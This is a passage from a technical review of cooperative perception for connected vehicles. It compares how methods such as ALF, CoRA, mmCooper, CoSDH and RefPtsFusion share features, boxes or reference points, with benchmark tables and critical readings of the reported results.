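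The tests of ALF used the real recordings in V2X-Real. The senders used PointPillars or SECOND with several cell sizes, and laser scanners with 64 or 128 beams. Earlier methods were trained with one type of sender and tested with another, in 64 combinations that included four fusion networks. ALF's mean AP@0.7 was 35.9% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest earlier method's. MPDA, CodeFilling and a system whose networks were all trained together each scored below 0.1 in some cases.

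The table shows one of the worst cases for the earlier methods, in which the new sender differed from the familiar one only in cell size. The last column gives the scores after further training with the new sender.

| Method | New sender, no retraining | New sender, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All networks trained together | 0.011 | 0.261 |
| MPDA | 0.073 | 0.310 |
| CodeFilling | 0.053 | 0.279 |
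| GenComm | 0.284 | 0.281 |
| ALF | 0.327 | not needed |

The test without retraining put the earlier methods at a disadvantage. To make a new sender's features fit, Bae and Ahn matched the number of channels with fixed random weights, which scramble the channels' meaning. Retraining closed much of the gap, though ALF still did better than each of the four methods in at least 42 of 48 combinations of encoders. When the earlier methods had trained with the senders from the start, ALF had the best mean AP@0.7 in 11 of 16 cases. ALF's main advantage is therefore that it works with a new sender without retraining.

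In a separate test, the sender had the same type of encoder and laser scanner as the ego vehicle. Mean AP@0.7 rose from 0.295 with no boxes to 0.333 with 20, then fell when the sender added more. Bae and Ahn suggest that the extra low-confidence boxes contain little information and may do harm. Passing the drawn grid to the fusion network without the synthesizer gave only 0.298.

Bae and Ahn do not compare ALF with simply merging the same boxes. In Song and colleagues' experiments on V2X-Real, merging boxes from three senders raised AP@0.7 by 0.048, while ALF's gain was 0.038 with 20 boxes from one sender. The two set-ups differ too much to rank the methods, so it remains unclear whether turning boxes into features improves on late fusion. Bae and Ahn also tested ALF only with exact positions and no delay.

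If the sender misses an object behind the van, the object stays missing, because without a box the synthesizer has only the ego vehicle's own features to work from, and these are almost empty there. Senders could include weak candidates, and the ego vehicle's network could then learn to combine two values of 0.3 in the same place. But the limit of 20 boxes removes the weakest candidates first. Box messages in Song and colleagues' experiments listed 36 objects on average, so a similar sender would have to leave out 16 of them.

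### Sending features and detections together

CoRA sends both. It uses features for accuracy and finished detections as protection against position errors.

In the feature branch of *CoRA*, each sender first transmits a map of its confidence in each cell. The ego vehicle multiplies each map by a request map like Where2comm's, then requests each cell's features only from the sender with the highest product. Since no two senders transmit the same cell, the total data sent stays nearly constant as more cars join. A fusion network combines the requested features with the ego vehicle's own. It is trained to imitate a second network that receives complete feature maps.

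This rule prevents the ego vehicle from combining weak evidence from two senders. If Car A and Car B each have a confidence of 0.3 for the pedestrian, the ego vehicle receives features from only one of them. Requesting each cell from two senders made almost no difference on OPV2V, where AP@0.7 went from 0.866 to 0.865. But that dataset contains only vehicles, and an average over all of them would barely reflect the rare cases in which combining weak evidence matters.

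In the object branch, senders transmit their detectors' output maps, which hold a score and box values for every cell. The ego vehicle compares these maps with its own to estimate how far each sender's detections are displaced in each cell. It then shifts the detections to correct for this and weights them by how well they match its own. This could lower the weight of a sender's detection of the hidden pedestrian, because the ego vehicle has no detection to match it. Finally, the system calibrates and merges the boxes from both branches.

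The introduction to *CoRA* gives an AP@0.7 of 86.58% on OPV2V "under extremely adverse conditions", but the results table lists this score for exact positions. With errors of 0.6 m in position and 0.6° in heading, CoRA did worse than a single car.

CoRA's reported gain of 19.02% is in percentage points, measured against a single car on DAIR-V2X with exact positions. The feature branch alone raised AP@0.7 from 44.57% to 63.59%, before the researchers added the branch that corrects position errors. The reported 82.2% reduction in communication is relative to other feature-sharing systems, since a single car sends nothing.

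Sending both kinds of data does not by itself protect against position errors. CoSDH also merges features and boxes, but it doesn't correct the boxes' positions. In CoRA's tests on OPV2V, CoSDH's AP@0.7 was 0.837 with exact positions. With errors of 0.4 m and 0.4°, it fell to 0.369, the lowest of the ten cooperative methods tested, while CoRA scored 0.720. On DAIR-V2X the scores were much closer, at 0.541 for CoSDH and 0.586 for CoRA.

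### Choosing what to send for each region

In mmCooper, the sender decides for each cell whether to send a box, features, or nothing. A small network gives every cell two confidence values, one for its features and one for its box. The sender discards the cells with the lowest values. For each remaining cell, it sends the box if the box has the higher value, and the features otherwise. It therefore sends a box for a clearly visible car and features for an uncertain shape, which the receiver can interpret using the surroundings.

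The ego vehicle fuses the features first. For each cell, it uses attention over a 3 × 3 block of cells in the sender's map, so a slightly misplaced feature can still contribute. A second attention network then uses the fused map to correct the received boxes and discard poor ones.

The researchers behind *mmCooper* tested it with a delay of 100 milliseconds and errors of 0.2 m and 0.2°. The table shows AP@0.7, with the last two rows for versions that share only one kind of data:

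| Method | OPV2V | DAIR-V2X | V2XSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle alone | 48.7 | 43.6 | 40.2 |
| Boxes | 59.5 | 34.5 | 30.8 |
| Full feature maps | 70.8 | 39.4 | 59.4 |
| mmCooper | 78.1 | 48.3 | 65.9 |
| mmCooper, features only | 76.8 | 44.1 | – |
| mmCooper, boxes only | 66.8 | 46.2 | – |

On DAIR-V2X, sharing plain boxes or full feature maps made the ego vehicle's perception worse than when it worked alone, while mmCooper improved it. Features contributed more on the simulated data and boxes more on the real recordings. The score on DAIR-V2X fell to 44.3 when the network that corrects boxes was removed, so much of the benefit there depends on correcting the boxes.

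mmCooper's reported message sizes are hard to interpret. On OPV2V, it sent about 9,000 times less data than the methods that share full feature maps, and slightly less than plain late fusion. Yet its filter keeps the top 70% of positions in each confidence map, and a message that small can hold the features of only a few positions. Either the cars send boxes instead of features for almost all the selected positions, or the reported size omits some of the data they exchange.

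*HydraCollab* uses nearly the opposite rule. Cars exchange features where both are confident and boxes where only one is, on the reasoning that fusing features helps little where their views do not overlap. The ego vehicle also chooses whether to request a sender's LiDAR features, radar features or a mixture, since noisy radar can make the mixture worse. On the simulated V2X-R dataset, HydraCollab had an AP@0.7 of 82.7, compared with 82.0 for Where2comm, and used 41% of the data. CoBEVT reached 86.8 with about 22 times as much data as HydraCollab. The rule saves bandwidth, but it cannot help with the pedestrian behind the van if neither Car A nor Car B is confident, because then neither sends features or a box.

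CoSDH handles these cases better because it distinguishes ground that the ego vehicle can see is empty from ground that it can't see. Where2comm's request map treats the two alike because both have low confidence. CoSDH instead counts the laser points in each cell, and the ego vehicle requests information only for cells with few or no points, such as those behind the van. The sender transmits the features of a requested cell if its own confidence is above 0.01, which Car A's 0.3 easily exceeds.

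Both cars' weak traces would therefore reach the ego vehicle, although CoSDH's maximum rule still does not add up repeated evidence.

To save bandwidth, the sender can raise the confidence threshold, and the boxes make up for some of the lost features. Xu and colleagues measured this on OPV2V with exact positions. Boxes added about 0.14 megabits per second for each sender:

| Confidence threshold | Data rate for features | AP@0.7, features only | AP@0.7, features and boxes |
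|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.26 Mbit/s | 92.95 | 92.99 |
| 0.02 | 1.82 Mbit/s | 92.60 | 92.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 Mbit/s | 90.67 | 92.23 |
| 0.07 | 0.05 Mbit/s | 87.60 | 91.68 |

When the link could carry many features, adding boxes barely changed the score. At the lowest data rate, adding them raised it by four points. Features and boxes together then used 0.19 megabits per second and scored 91.68. Boxes alone used about the same rate and scored 87.18, so adding a few features to a box list raised the score by more than four points on this dataset. A version that used 0.68 megabits per second in total, close to the rate that commercial radios achieved in the CooperScene recordings, scored 92.73.

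CoSDH also improved detection on the real recordings in DAIR-V2X, where its AP@0.7 was 63.8 at 1.4 megabits per second, compared with 55.5 for the ego vehicle alone.

### Adding features only between matching networks

*From Features to Reference Points* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents RefPtsFusion, a system in which what a car sends depends on whether the receiving car runs the same network. The sender always transmits the centre position of each detected object, called a reference point, and can add the object's velocity and size. If both cars run the same network, the sender also transmits object queries, like those in UniV2X, for its most confident detections.

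The ego vehicle's network detects objects by sampling its own features around a set of reference points. The ego vehicle matches each reference point it receives with the nearest of its own, if there is one within a fixed distance. It keeps its own position for matched points and adds the unmatched received points to its set, so the network also samples its features there. If the sender has included queries, the ego vehicle adds their values to those of its own matching queries.

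Zhu and colleagues tested the system on M3CAD, a dataset for cooperative driving with 204 sequences. AMOTA measures tracking accuracy, and the data rates are upper limits at five frames a second:

| Method | Tracking, AMOTA | Lanes, IoU | Distant occupancy, IoU | Error of planned path | Data rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle alone | 0.254 | 53.8 | 65.4 | 0.401 m | – |
| Reference points | 0.671 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 0.300 m | 53 KB/s |
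| Reference points with velocity | 0.698 | 58.3 | 62.3 | 0.307 m | 88 KB/s |
| All queries (UniV2X) | 0.697 | 55.6 | 63.8 | 0.221 m | 4,693 KB/s |
| Full feature maps | 0.812 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 0.234 m | 200,000 KB/s |

The limits assume 900 points per frame, but usually only about ten are worth sending, so the actual rate is nearer 3 KB per second. Reference points gave most of the improvement in tracking but made the map of distant occupied areas slightly worse than the ego vehicle's own. Full feature maps improved the map of distant areas by eight points.

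Adding the ten most confident queries raised the tracking score from 0.671 to 0.698, while adding 100 raised it only to 0.689. On average, only about five of a sender's queries corresponded to real objects, so most of a longer list was noise. ALF's accuracy also fell when senders added more than 20 boxes.

To imitate senders of different quality, the team replaced the sender's detections with the true objects, then removed some or added false ones. AMOTA was 0.706 with the complete list, 0.697 with 60% of the objects missing and 0.692 with 50% false alarms. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as robustness. But if losing more than half of the messages' content barely lowers AMOTA, it is unclear how much of the rise from 0.254 comes from the messages. Part of it may come from training. The researchers suggest a similar explanation for the better lane maps, which is that training with shared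 points improved the network's own features. Testing the trained network without messages would separate the two effects.

In one of their example scenes, which resembles the case of the hidden pedestrian, the sender detects an object that the ego vehicle misses. When the sender shares only the object's position, the ego vehicle picks up the object in one frame, but the detection fades in the next. When the sender also shares the velocity, the ego vehicle keeps tracking the object. A reference point directs the network to a location, but the network may not keep the object for long if the ego vehicle's own features contain little evidence there.

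### Which losses each design removes

In this table, abstraction loss means the sensor evidence that a sender discards when it reduces its data to finished results.

| Design | Abstraction loss | Sender errors | Feature incompatibility | Task misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALF | remains | partly removed: the decoder can outweigh a false box | removed | remains: senders must detect objects |
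| CoRA | reduced: one sender's features per cell | positions corrected | remains | remains |
| mmCooper | reduced in cells sent as features | boxes corrected or dropped | remains | remains |
| HydraCollab | reduced only where both cars are confident | remain | remains | remains |
| CoSDH | reduced: very low threshold | scores lowered, positions not corrected | remains | remains |
| RefPtsFusion | remains for points, reduced by queries | partly removed: the network can drop a false point | removed for points, remains for queries | partly removed: the receiver can use points for several tasks |

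Of these designs, only ALF and RefPtsFusion without queries work with any sender's network, and they recover none of the evidence lost to abstraction. The designs that do recover discarded evidence need features the receiver can decode. Combining them with a translator such as MPDA might remove both the abstraction loss and the incompatibility between networks, but the translator would have to preserve weak evidence, and on V2X-Real translated features were often worse than boxes for pedestrians.

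Task misalignment is the least explored of the four. In RefPtsFusion, the receiving car used object positions while mapping lanes and planning a path, but the sending car still had to detect objects. A car that produces only a lane map has no box or reference point to send. Of the systems that share features, STAMP comes closest to covering this case because it translates features between cars with different tasks. However, it does not also send boxes.
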